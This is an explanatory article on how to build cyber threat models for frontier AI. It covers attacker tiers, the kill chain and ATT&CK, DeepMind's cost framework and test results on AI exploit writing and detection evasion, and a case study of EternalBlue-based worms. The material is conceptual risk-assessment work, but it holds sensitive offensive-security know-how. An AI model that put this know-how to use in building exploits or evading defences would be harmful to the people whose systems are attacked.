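# Cyber threat models for frontier AI: dividing malware development and attacks into steps to assess risk

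## What a cyber threat model is and the terms it uses

A cyber threat model for artificial intelligence is a structured account of who could use an AI model to attack computers, what steps they would take, and how much harm would follow. Several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, test their systems on hacking tasks. But even if a new model solves most of the exercises that professional hackers train on, someone still has to estimate how much more damage to expect once criminals and spies can use it.

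*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, points out that so few threat models are public that a weak evaluation result does not clearly mean an AI model is safe, nor a strong one that it is too dangerous. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem for defenders. Its example is reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its finished form. A company cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or to rewrite its plans for handling incidents.

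### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security engineers use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean an analysis that starts from a thing to protect and lists the adversaries, the ways in and the defences. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, did this for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. It listed 38 ways to steal them, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in, and rated how feasible each would be for attackers at five levels of capability. An organisation can use such a list to choose its defences.

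An AI risk assessor starts from a capability and has no single target to defend. Halstead and Righetti use "threat model" in much the sense of "risk model", which connects the capability to a harm and estimates how large or likely that harm is. Following a draft from the US standards agency NIST, they specify the type of attack, the capability that makes it possible, the attacker, and the outcome. In their case, the attack is a worm that destroys data, the capability is writing unusually powerful exploits, the attacker can be anyone, and the outcome is economic damage above $1 billion.

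Even a good model of this kind does not determine how much risk to accept. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. The same estimate of harm could therefore exceed California's threshold but be far below OpenAI's.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and worms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a program that manages office printers for thousands of firms might accept print jobs over a network without checking one part of each job, because its programmers forgot to add the check. The flaw does nothing by itself. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. In this example, it could be a malformed print job that makes the print server run the attacker's commands.

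Security specialists call this remote code execution, because the attacker needs no physical access to the machine. Other exploits achieve less on their own. One may give an ordinary user's account administrator privileges, and another may break out of a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage a program can do. Attackers often chain several exploits together.

While the printer company does not know of the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no patch (an update that removes the flaw) exists. Once the company learns of it, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, or n-day, where n is the number of days since the company found out. The company then writes a patch, but customers may take a while to install it. This delay can matter as much as the time before the company learned of the flaw. According to figures cited by Halstead and Righetti, a 2004 change to Microsoft's default update settings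 raised the share of Windows XP users who were up to date from 5% to 90%.

Malware is software written to do harm, and its payload is the part that produces the intended effect. An attacker who has taken over the print server could install a payload that encrypts the firm's files for ransom, or one that secretly copies them. If the malware then finds and infects other vulnerable print servers without further work by the attacker, it is a worm.

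Real worms show why it helps to keep these parts separate. ILOVEYOU, in 2000, needed people to open an email attachment and still reached about 50 million systems. Sasser, in 2004, needed no action from its victims and infected between 500,000 and a million machines, but had no destructive payload; all its damage came from the network traffic it created. WannaCry, in 2017, also spread without user action and encrypted files on about 230,000 systems. It infected fewer machines than either, yet Halstead and Righetti count it among the most economically damaging cyberattacks on record, so the number of infections is a poor measure of harm.

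### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A researcher who discovers that a malformed print job crashes the printer program has shown that the flaw is real. Making the program carry out an attacker's instructions is much harder. It requires knowledge of how the program uses memory and of the protections around it, and the exploit may get only one chance to work.

*Introducing SOLVE* describes a scoring system from Irregular, a company that tests AI for dangerous hacking skills. The system scores the difficulty of discovering flaws separately from the difficulty of writing an exploit. An assessor rates from 0 to 10 how hard the flaws in an exercise are to discover, then, assuming the flaws are already known, rates how hard the exploit is to write. The other two scores cover reading the code and specialist knowledge. The overall score stays close to the score for the hardest part, so an easy discovery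 does little to offset a difficult exploit.

AI models have shown the same split. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how models from the AI company Anthropic performed on ExploitBench, an academic test built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the flawed software and the patch that had since fixed it, so it did not have to discover the flaw. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41. One other model on the scoreboard did so on two, with the help of proprietary software built around it. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

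In an earlier comparison, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A test that only measured whether a model could trigger a flaw would have missed most of the difference between the two models. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts between July 2025 and January 2026, when frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. Within months, the improvement in exploitation led them to warn that some of the forecasts looked conservative.

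### Five levels of attacker

How much a model's help matters depends on who receives it. RAND's 2024 report sorts cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Halstead and Righetti used these levels to define five classes of threat actor, TA1 to TA5, and classified each attacker by the most demanding operation it can carry out. The time and money figures below are for a single operation.

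| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100–1,000 |
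| TA4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| TA5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

An operation's level can differ from its actor's, because states at the top of the scale also mount modest operations. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to a TA4 actor and NotPetya, another destructive worm of 2017, to a TA5 actor, but class neither attack as an OC4 or OC5 operation. Budgets can also mislead because, as RAND's researchers note, a state that has spent decades building tools and access pays far less for its next attack than a newcomer would.

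They also acknowledge that a single scale hides real differences between attackers. The clearest example is the middle level, OC3. In RAND's definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full, OC3 covers both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates. An employee has little money and perhaps little skill, but is already inside the organization. RAND grouped the two because defending against them takes a similar investment. GovAI's version leaves out insiders, so an assessor worried about an employee with an AI assistant has to treat that case separately.

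The counts in the last column are the least certain numbers in the table. They come from a pilot survey of cybersecurity specialists and practised forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each of its two rounds, and Halstead and Righetti recruited the specialists largely because they were available. Each state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it employs. The estimates put roughly a hundred TA2 attackers in the world for every one at TA3. If AI gave all of them the abilities of a TA3 group, the number of attackers at that level would grow about a hundredfold, and the increase would still be large if the counts were off by a factor of two or three.

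### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much an AI model improves what an attacker can do, compared with the tools already available. If a model repeats a public description of the printer flaw to someone who could have found it with a search engine, the uplift is close to zero. If it turns that description into a working exploit for someone who could not have written one, the uplift is large. A TA5 state with its own exploit writers might save only a few hours by getting the same exploit from the model.

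A claim of uplift therefore needs to specify an attacker, a task and a length of time. Halstead and Righetti built their survey around one such claim, that access to frontier AI lets a quarter of TA2 attackers write a defined class of very powerful exploit within three months of full-time work. A study could in principle test that claim, but it could not test a claim of "significant" uplift, the sort of wording many developers use.

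Marginal risk is the risk a capability adds to what would exist without it. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage and has a 10% chance of happening this year, so the expected damage is $1 billion. If a new AI model raises the chance to 15%, the expected damage rises to $1.5 billion, and the model's marginal risk is $500 million. Withholding the model would not remove the original $1 billion.

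High uplift does not always mean high marginal risk. The people who gain the ability may not want to use it, and the printer company can run the same model on its own code and patch the flaw first. Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more over time. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Halstead and Righetti compare a hypothetical future model with a world in which AI stops improving. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one may find a small increase each time and overlook the total increase.

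### More attackers, more attacks, and attacks without people

Rodriguez and colleagues separate three ways in which AI could increase the risk of cyberattacks. Capability uplift lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. For example, it could let a hobbyist produce the printer exploit. Throughput uplift lets people who could already attack do so faster and against more targets. A criminal group that once spent a week studying each victim might study fifty in the same time. In the third, autonomous systems carry out attacks with no person directing the steps.

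The first two are connected because both depend on how much work an attack takes. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has kept many would-be attackers out. If a model does part of the work, newcomers can attempt attacks and established groups can attempt them more often. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025 and concluded that AI at that time mostly added speed and scale. Given the exploit results from 2026, we can't safely assume that this is still true.

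Autonomous attacks also remove the limit set by human attention. A criminal group has a limited number of skilled operators, who can work only so many hours. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that fully autonomous systems could run continuously against many targets at once. Developers' policies have converged on this risk and on the risk that AI could help people with little expertise. They cover skilled, well-funded groups much less, although these groups could do the most harm. An assessment that tests only whether AI helps novices would miss a tenfold increase in a criminal syndicate's productivity.

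### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the risks, sets capability thresholds in advance, and commits to testing for them and to adding safeguards when a model reaches one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a plan and follow it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that every member firm's framework listed advanced cyber threats as a key risk, though Halstead and Righetti later noted that Anthropic's 2026 policy did not include cyber risk. Without a threat model, a developer has little basis for choosing which capability to test, where to set the threshold, or which safeguard would hinder an attacker. The Forum says that how test performance translates into risk is one of the questions its members have yet to answer.

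## Dividing an attack into steps

No single list of steps fits every cyberattack. A teenager who guesses a password and a military unit that shuts down a power station take almost entirely different steps, and an AI model that helps one may be useless to the other. An assessor therefore has to choose a particular attack before dividing it into steps.

### Choosing the scenario

Halstead and Righetti defined their worm scenario using the four parts of NIST's draft guideline, AI 800-1 (attack, capability, actor and outcome). They left the actor open but narrowed the other three. For the attack, they chose worms that damage data, which excluded worms that only clog networks, worms that build botnets (groups of hijacked computers, often used to send spam or flood websites with traffic), sabotage of physical equipment, and espionage. For the capability, they chose exploit writing, which excluded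 phishing, writing the rest of the malware, and everything an intruder does after getting in. For the outcome, they counted only economic damage, which excluded harm to health and political harm from events such as China's theft of security-clearance records on millions of Americans in 2015.

These exclusions make an estimate possible but limit what it can show. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one capability seemed to hold most attackers back, whereas espionage and attacks on infrastructure need a much wider range of skills. If a model improved at many of those skills but still wrote poor exploits, a developer who had assessed only the worm scenario would report little added risk, even though the model was very useful to spies.

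Some assessors also specify the victim. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built their scenarios from an actor, a target and an attack method. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. The researchers considered adding the attacker's intent and the strength of the victim's defences, but decided that the first three features largely determine both. They classified actors by RAND's five levels and grouped targets using American and British lists of critical sectors.

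This produces far too many combinations to model, so the researchers kept nine. They favoured attacks with a long record, such as ransomware against companies. They dropped unrealistic combinations (hobbyists can rarely attack critical infrastructure), near-duplicates, and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. In two pairs of scenarios, the main difference is the size of the victim. In one of these pairs, the same class of criminals extorts a small firm and a large one, so the researchers can examine whether AI would help those criminals successfully attack better-defended victims.

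Murray and colleagues filtered scenarios by expected benefit from AI, so the share of their nine in which AI does help is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. Filtering by historical record can miss attacks that almost nobody has had the skill to mount, because they have almost no history. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers start with the most severe outcomes, drawing on cases such as NotPetya or the Morris worm of 1988, and work back to the actor, the vulnerability and the stages that could produce them. This is more likely to catch a rare disaster, but it can also use a lot of effort on attacks that nobody is close to carrying out. An assessor with time for only a few scenarios probably needs some chosen by each method.

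### The kill chain

Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, developed the best-known way to divide an attack, a seven-stage model called the kill chain. The table follows a ransomware attack on the faulty print server from the previous section through all seven stages. It also gives the closest categories in MITRE ATT&CK, the other common system, though the two systems match only approximately.

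| Kill chain stage | What the attacker does | Attack on the print server | Closest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Learns which firms use the faulty program | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code | Combines an exploit with a payload that encrypts files | Resource Development |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | Sends the malformed print job | Initial Access |
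| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to run the code | Makes the server obey the attacker's commands | Initial Access, Execution |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Sets up malware that survives a restart | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to the malware | Sends it instructions from outside the firm | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | Encrypts the firm's files and demands payment | Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

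Defenders like the kill chain because it shows them where they could interrupt an attack. If the print server's firewall rejects the malformed job, the attacker never reaches the later stages, however good the ransomware is.

Malware development is part of the weaponization stage. Attackers usually do this work on their own machines, where the victim cannot see it, so defenders tend to know this stage only from what it produces. An AI company can sometimes see more, because an attacker who asks its model for help with malware leaves a record of the request. The quality of the malware matters mostly in later stages. For example, malware that security software fails to recognise helps the attacker during installation and afterwards. An assessor who looks at only one stage could miss either the development work or its effect on the attack.

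The kill chain combines too much work in one stage, as the last row of the table shows. An attacker who controls one print server still has to find the computers that hold valuable files, steal an administrator's password and move from machine to machine (lateral movement). In a large company, this can be most of the work. The kill chain is also poorly suited to attacks without malware. A criminal who buys a stolen password and logs in with it has nothing to weaponize and may have nothing to install.

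### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has more categories and a different structure. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as initial access to a network. A technique is a way to achieve it, such as emailing a malicious attachment to a chosen employee. MITRE's analysts add techniques they have seen real attackers use. The edition Murray and colleagues used has 14 tactics, all listed in the table.

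In ATT&CK, writing malware is one technique under Resource Development, alongside buying malware and renting servers. What the malware does once it is running comes under other tactics. Encrypting files for ransom is part of Impact, and hiding from security software is part of Defense Evasion. So an assessor who wants to know how much an AI model helps with malware has to look at the whole catalogue, not just Resource Development.

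MITRE displays the tactics as columns, but Murray and colleagues warn against reading them as a sequence from left to right. Real attackers change the order, return to the same tactic several times and leave some tactics out. ATT&CK provides terms for describing what attackers do, and an assessor has to work out which steps a particular attack includes and in what order.

The catalogue also doesn't measure how hard a technique is, how often it works or how much damage follows. It records observed behaviour, so it will lag if AI leads attackers to do something new. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) point out that the established frameworks were not designed with AI-assisted attackers in mind. They belong to the Google DeepMind team that tried to fill this gap.

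### Google DeepMind's framework

The team's 2025 framework uses both systems and adds cost. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that some attacks are rare because one or more stages are expensive, as the search for a zero-day often is. An AI model that did most of that search in a day could make such attacks much more common, even if it didn't help with the other stages. A test score would therefore matter most where it showed that an expensive stage had become cheaper.

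To track these costs, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a basket of typical attacks, similar to the basket of goods that statisticians price every year to measure inflation. Assessors could use it to estimate how much each new AI model changes the cost of attacking. The basket would be updated as attackers changed their methods.

The team's main source was a set of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. It included activity on Google's Gemini models by government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Some groups looked up published vulnerabilities or researched a target organisation's staff. Others asked for help adding encryption to existing malware, making fraudulent business emails more convincing, or finding sensitive documents in a large collection. The team also consulted specialists, incident databases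 and reports from security companies. It selected attacks that were common, caused serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

Google's records of Gemini use show where attackers asked for help, not where that help changed the result of an attack. A group might ask for hundreds of email drafts because the model writes them well, and never ask for a zero-day vulnerability because its members know the model cannot find one. Counting requests would then make email look like the main concern. The records also don't show what the same groups did with other companies' models. They are good evidence of what attackers wanted to do with AI at the time, but weaker evidence of which steps were holding them back.

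The team then chose seven representative attack chains. The paper describes six of them: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a website or network so that nobody can use it), intercepting communications, SQL injection (tricking a website's database into running the attacker's commands) and zero-day attacks. Murray and colleagues, who started from this list, give the seventh as cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit. They found that the categories did not describe complete attacks, since phishing, for instance, may be only the first step in a theft or a ransomware attack. Their own scenarios instead use fuller descriptions, such as a break-in through a public-facing application followed by double extortion, in which criminals typically both encrypt a victim's files and threaten to publish them.

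### From bottlenecks to a score

For each stage of each chain, Rodriguez and colleagues would have an assessor estimate how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. A stage where attackers face large obstacles is a bottleneck. The assessor then judges whether AI could substantially reduce those obstacles. Both conditions matter because AI might make an easy stage even easier without producing many more attacks, while a difficult stage that AI cannot help with remains a barrier.

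Next, the assessor designs tests for the bottlenecks. Ideally, these would imitate real conditions, including incomplete information and active defences, and would measure how much easier the model makes each step. For example, testers could compare how long people take to complete a step with and without the model. They could also check how reliably the step succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and whether the model can repeat the work against new targets.

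Finally, the assessor combines the results into a single "cost differential score" for the model. A higher score means the model could change the economics of attacks more. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest the score could be an average weighted by how common or serious each attack or bottleneck is.

The choice of weights could easily decide the result. For example, a basket might contain only two attacks, and a model might cut the cost of phishing by 50% and the cost of a zero-day attack by 10%. If the assessor weights by frequency and phishing makes up 90% of attacks, the average reduction is 46%. If the assessor weights by severity and gives zero-day attacks 90% of the weight, the average is 14%. Both numbers are correct, but a developer with a threshold of 30% would restrict the model in the first case and release it in the second.

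A percentage saving also poorly describes a step that used to be impossible for the attacker. A hobbyist who could never have written an exploit has no earlier figure to compare with. If a model lets the hobbyist produce one with a week's work, that may be the most important change in the assessment, but there is no obvious way to include it in an average of savings.

Rodriguez and colleagues published the model's success rates on their tests and a chart of the stages where they thought costs might fall. They did not publish a cost differential score for the model. They therefore demonstrated how to choose and organise tests, but only proposed the final calculation.

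Google has continued to estimate costs step by step for a later model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) cites the 2025 framework as related work. For the report, staff studied several high-impact attacks and worked with specialists to estimate what each step had cost and whether foreseeable advances in AI could substantially reduce that cost. Using specific attacks should help with the problem that Murray and colleagues identified, since a real attack has a beginning and an end.

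### What the 50 tests found

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, which outside organisations had helped to write. The challenges were not public, so the model could not have seen the answers during training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by entering commands into a simulated computer system, with a limit of 30 commands per attempt.

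The model solved 11 or 12 of the 50 tasks, depending on the part of the paper. The total in the summary is 12: both of the trivial "strawman" tasks, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. But the paper's list of successes contains four easy tasks, four medium ones and one hard one, which makes 11 with the two strawman tasks. A remark elsewhere that the model solved half of the easy tasks fits the list better than the summary. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 individual attempts, or 16%.

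The results varied considerably by skill:

| Skill | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and leaving no traces) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one. It often made small mistakes in its commands, which added up over long tasks. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or repeat slight variations of a failed approach. It did better on the tasks about avoiding detection, possibly because they usually needed fewer exact commands in a row.

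They also concluded that other researchers' tests had paid too little attention to evasion and persistence, where AI might help attackers more than people realised. This was a useful correction, since most tests at the time were about finding and exploiting flaws. The 40% figure needs some care, though, because the model did much better when it could see exactly how the detector worked. In a task that involved searching a large file system without setting off a detector, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with that information and 5% without it. In a similar task that involved encrypting files, the rate fell from 44% to 10%. Attackers seldom have a full description of the victim's defences, so the lower numbers are probably closer to what the model could have done for them.

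Of the tasks the paper lists, the model succeeded most often, in 66% of attempts, at one the testers had rated medium rather than easy. The task was to find and exploit an already disclosed flaw in a small web server. Specialists' views of what is hard for people are a reasonable guide to where human attackers get stuck, but they are less reliable for predicting where AI will help. This is one reason to test the steps as well as ask experts about them.

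Stage labels can also mislead a reader who wants to know about malware. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted a sample of their tasks by kill chain stage, and under weaponization they listed topics such as using valid accounts and exploiting a public-facing application, both of which ATT&CK treats as ways of getting into a network. The weaponization tasks are therefore the wrong ones to use as a measure of malware writing. The 30% for malware development comes from a separate grouping by skill.

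The table shows where one AI model from late 2024 was weak. Its low score for exploitation in particular is out of date, given the exploit results of 2026.

### How finely to divide

The kill chain has seven stages and ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, so an assessor could describe the same attack with five steps or with fifty. Smaller steps can be easier to estimate. A specialist may have no idea how likely a criminal group is to extort a hospital successfully, but a fairly good idea of how often such groups get past a certain type of login. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking up a question makes estimates more accurate in some cases. It also shows disagreements that a single question about total risk would miss. The respondents in their survey gave broadly similar estimates of the total risk from worms, but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release one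 and how capable mid-level attackers were.

Dividing an attack into more steps also creates more room for error. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and an AI model raises each chance to 90%. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.8⁵, about 33%, to 0.9⁵, about 59%. If someone else divides the same attack into ten steps and uses the same percentages, the chance rises from about 11% to about 35%. AI therefore appears to make success nearly twice as likely with five steps, but more than three times as likely with ten. Experts ought to give smaller steps a higher chance of success, which would remove the discrepancy, but the method doesn't require them to.

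Experts' errors at different steps often won't cancel out, because someone who overestimates AI's ability at one step is likely to overestimate it at the next. Multiplying the estimates then makes the combined error larger.

The steps may also depend on each other. Imagine that half of all attackers are experts who succeed at everything, and half are beginners who fail at everything. An assessor would correctly estimate a 50% chance of success at each step. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes the whole attack is also 50%, because the experts always finish. But multiplying the estimates gives 12.5% for three steps and about 0.1% for ten. Real attackers are less extreme, but those who are skilled at one step tend to be skilled at others. An assessor can reduce the error by making separate estimates for each class of attacker, or by estimating the chance of success at each step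 given that the attacker has completed the previous ones.

Halstead and Righetti also worry about choices that readers cannot easily check. Every additional step needs a definition, a source of data and a rule for combining it with the other steps, and a researcher who makes dozens of these decisions can influence the result unintentionally. They cite research in forecasting and econometrics which found that simple models generally do at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are scarce. Data on severe cyberattacks are very scarce. Halstead and Righetti therefore used only three quantities for each class of attacker: capability, willingness and damage.

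In retrospect, Halstead and Righetti thought they had divided the problem into slightly too few parts, and wrote that a separate estimate for the number of attackers might have been better. They had defined willingness as the chance that at least one attacker in a class would release a worm if able to. That chance depends on how many attackers are in the class, and their classes range from about five states to roughly a million hobbyists. Two experts could agree about how malicious hobbyists are and still give different answers because they assumed different numbers of hobbyists.

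A step is worth dividing when its parts need different estimates and someone has evidence about them. Murray and colleagues follow similar rules. They start with ATT&CK's tactics and split a tactic into techniques only if the techniques are essential to the scenario and AI would affect them differently. They leave a tactic whole if attackers almost always succeed at it, because more detail would hardly change the result. They also leave it whole if nobody knows how the attacker would go about it, as with many state operations. In a list of five ways a foreign intelligence service might enter a network, much of the detail would be guesswork, even though the list can look more rigorous than a single estimate.

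Once modelers have split a tactic into techniques, they must decide how the techniques combine. For example, an attacker might have two techniques for getting into a network, with independent success rates of 50% and 40%. If the attack needs both, the chance of getting in is 20%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 70%. If either is enough but the attacker has time for only one, it is between 40% and 50%, depending on how likely the attacker is to pick each one. Murray and colleagues call these cases AND, OR and CHOICE. Because the rule affects the result so much, it helps to check it before disputing the percentages.

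### Why SaferAI did not use attack trees

Security engineers have long used attack trees to work out how someone might break into a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the different ways to reach it branch out below, each divided into smaller steps. For the company with the faulty print server, one branch might go through the server, another through a stolen password, and a third through a bribed employee. An engineer who knows the network can see which branch is easiest and block it.

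Murray and colleagues considered building a tree for a typical network of each kind and treating it as representative, but rejected the idea for three reasons. AI might help attackers a lot on one network and very little on another, which a single example would not show. Data about specific network configurations are scarce, because incident statistics usually cover whole industries or types of attack. A detailed tree would also need so many expert estimates, including estimates of how each step affects the others, that gathering them might be impossible.

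They chose ATT&CK's tactics as a more general level of description, and preferred them to the kill chain because the 14 tactics can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long operation. This suits an AI developer, which has to assess harm across thousands of different victims. A hospital that wants to protect its own network would learn more from an attack tree.

Murray and colleagues still had to make several simplifications to use ATT&CK's tactics. They treat each tactic as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who finds half of a company's valuable files counts as having found all or none of them. They ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic, even if the attacker uses it several times. They also sometimes assume that Resource Development, which includes writing malware, always succeeds. In those cases, they account for failures to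 produce working malware by lowering the number of attempted attacks, since an attacker without working malware never starts the attack.

This last choice is reasonable, but it can confuse a reader looking for the effect of AI on malware development. If AI lets more people write working ransomware, the result may show up as more attackers or more attempts, with no change in the chance of success for Resource Development. Someone who checked only the success rates would conclude that AI had made no difference.

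### Faults a reviewer should look for

Many published diagrams of attacks treat every step as compulsory. If a diagram includes persistence (access that survives a restart) with a 60% chance of success, that step cuts the estimated risk by 40%. But a ransomware group that encrypts everything within an hour may not need persistence at all. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. They acknowledge that some optional steps improve an attacker's chances and that their method cannot represent these steps. A reviewer can check whether the attack could still succeed without each step. This check is worth repeating when a new AI model comes out, since an attacker with a strong enough exploit may no longer need to trick an employee into opening a file.

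Diagrams also tend to show an attack as a straight line, but attackers repeat steps. An intruder in a large network looks around, steals a password, moves to another machine and looks around again. The second move may be much easier than the first, because a method that worked once will often work again. Attackers also retry steps that fail, and the number of tries they get depends on the step. Someone writing malware on a private computer can fail a hundred times and lose only time. If an AI model produces a working program in only 5% of attempts, 14 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. An intruder trying to avoid detection on a victim's network might be caught on the first failure. A 5% success rate could therefore be alarming for malware development but close to harmless for evasion.

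A decomposition may also describe the steps well but omit what AI changes about them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives a useful checklist. It covers the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human interventions and physical constraints that remain; and whether the same capability might help defenders. An assessment that reports only "uplift in malware development" leaves out all of this. It could mean that the model helped an expert finish a day sooner, or that it allowed a beginner to produce something that used to take a team.

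The easiest mistake to miss is leaving out the attack's final outcome, because a diagram can look complete without it. Security tests often end when the model finds the flag or takes control of a machine, and assessors sometimes end their scenarios there too. But an attacker who controls a firm's print server could encrypt its files, copy its customer records or wait for a more useful moment. A firm with good backups might recover from the encryption in a few days, but it couldn't make the stolen records private again. If the scenario ends at "network compromised", the assessor may have an excellent estimate of the likelihood of compromise but no estimate of harm to multiply it by.

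## A worked case: the steps in building a destructive worm

Halstead and Righetti define the final outcome of their worm scenario as damage above $1 billion and divide the work leading to it into two parts. The first is obtaining a very powerful exploit, which they call an elite exploit. The second is everything else: writing the code that spreads the worm, writing or buying a payload, putting the pieces together and testing the result. They hypothesize that the exploit is substantially harder than all the other work combined.

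This division has only two parts, compared with ATT&CK's 14 tactics, but in 2017 different people did each part. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the exploits, a group of hackers stole and published them, and North Korea then used them to build WannaCry and Russia to build NotPetya. An assessor can therefore see what happened when attackers didn't have to write the exploits, supposedly the hardest part, themselves.

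### The four features of an elite exploit

An exploit is elite only if it needs no action from the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, runs with administrator privileges or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

The first feature, which security specialists call zero-click, affects how fast and how far a worm spreads. If a worm needs someone to open a file on every machine it reaches, it stops at every machine where nobody does. Defenders can also slow it by telling people what not to open. Some specialists call an exploit zero-click even if the victim has to visit a web page, but Halstead and Righetti don't.

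Remote code execution lets the worm run on a machine the attacker has never had access to. The worm can then damage files on that machine and search for the next one to infect. Without remote code execution, the attacker would have to find some other way into each computer.

High privileges mostly increase the harm each infection does. Malware with an ordinary user's privileges can encrypt that user's documents, but it often can't alter the backups. NotPetya, which had the highest level of privileges on Windows, damaged the records that a computer needs to start up and find its files, so many victims could not repair their machines. High privileges also help malware spread inside a company's network.

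The number of vulnerable systems limits the number of victims. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that both worms used, worked on about 400 million systems before Microsoft released a patch, which is 40 times the minimum in the definition.

The cut-offs are partly arbitrary. A worm that worked on 9 million systems, or that could encrypt people's documents but not their backups, might still do enormous damage. The definition also doesn't require a zero-day. Microsoft had already patched the flaws that both worms exploited, but many of its customers hadn't installed the patch.

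### What happened after the leak

The NSA had EternalBlue by 2012 and used it in secret for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry started spreading four weeks later, on 12 May, and NotPetya followed on 27 June.

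North Korea had been working on WannaCry before the leak. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version that could not spread from one computer to another. The leak seems to have supplied that ability, which makes WannaCry good evidence for the hypothesis.

NotPetya is weaker evidence. Russian hackers began work on it in December 2016, and they may have had the NSA tools by February 2017, well before the public did. They also depended less on the exploits. They reached their first victims by compromising accounting software that about 80% of Ukrainian companies used, and NotPetya could use passwords taken from infected computers to spread to patched ones. Without the NSA exploits it would have spread less, but it might still have been very destructive.

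Halstead and Righetti suggest that the leak may have mattered to these states because they couldn't write elite exploits themselves, or because they could but were saving them for espionage, since using an exploit in a worm reveals the flaw to everyone. The states lost nothing by using the leaked exploits in a worm, because Microsoft had already released the patch. Halstead and Righetti aren't sure which explanation is right, though they think Russia could probably write elite exploits and North Korea probably couldn't.

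The two explanations lead to different worries about AI. If attackers lacked the ability, AI could give it to them. If they had the ability but were saving their exploits, AI could increase the risk even from the most capable states by making exploits easier to replace, which would give them less reason to save the ones they have.

A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with two in WannaCry, but had no destructive payload. Its developer shut it down within weeks, after it attracted media attention. Nobody knows how many people made it or how skilled they were, but it shows that once the exploits were public, someone else could quickly build a complicated worm with them.

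### The record of earlier worms

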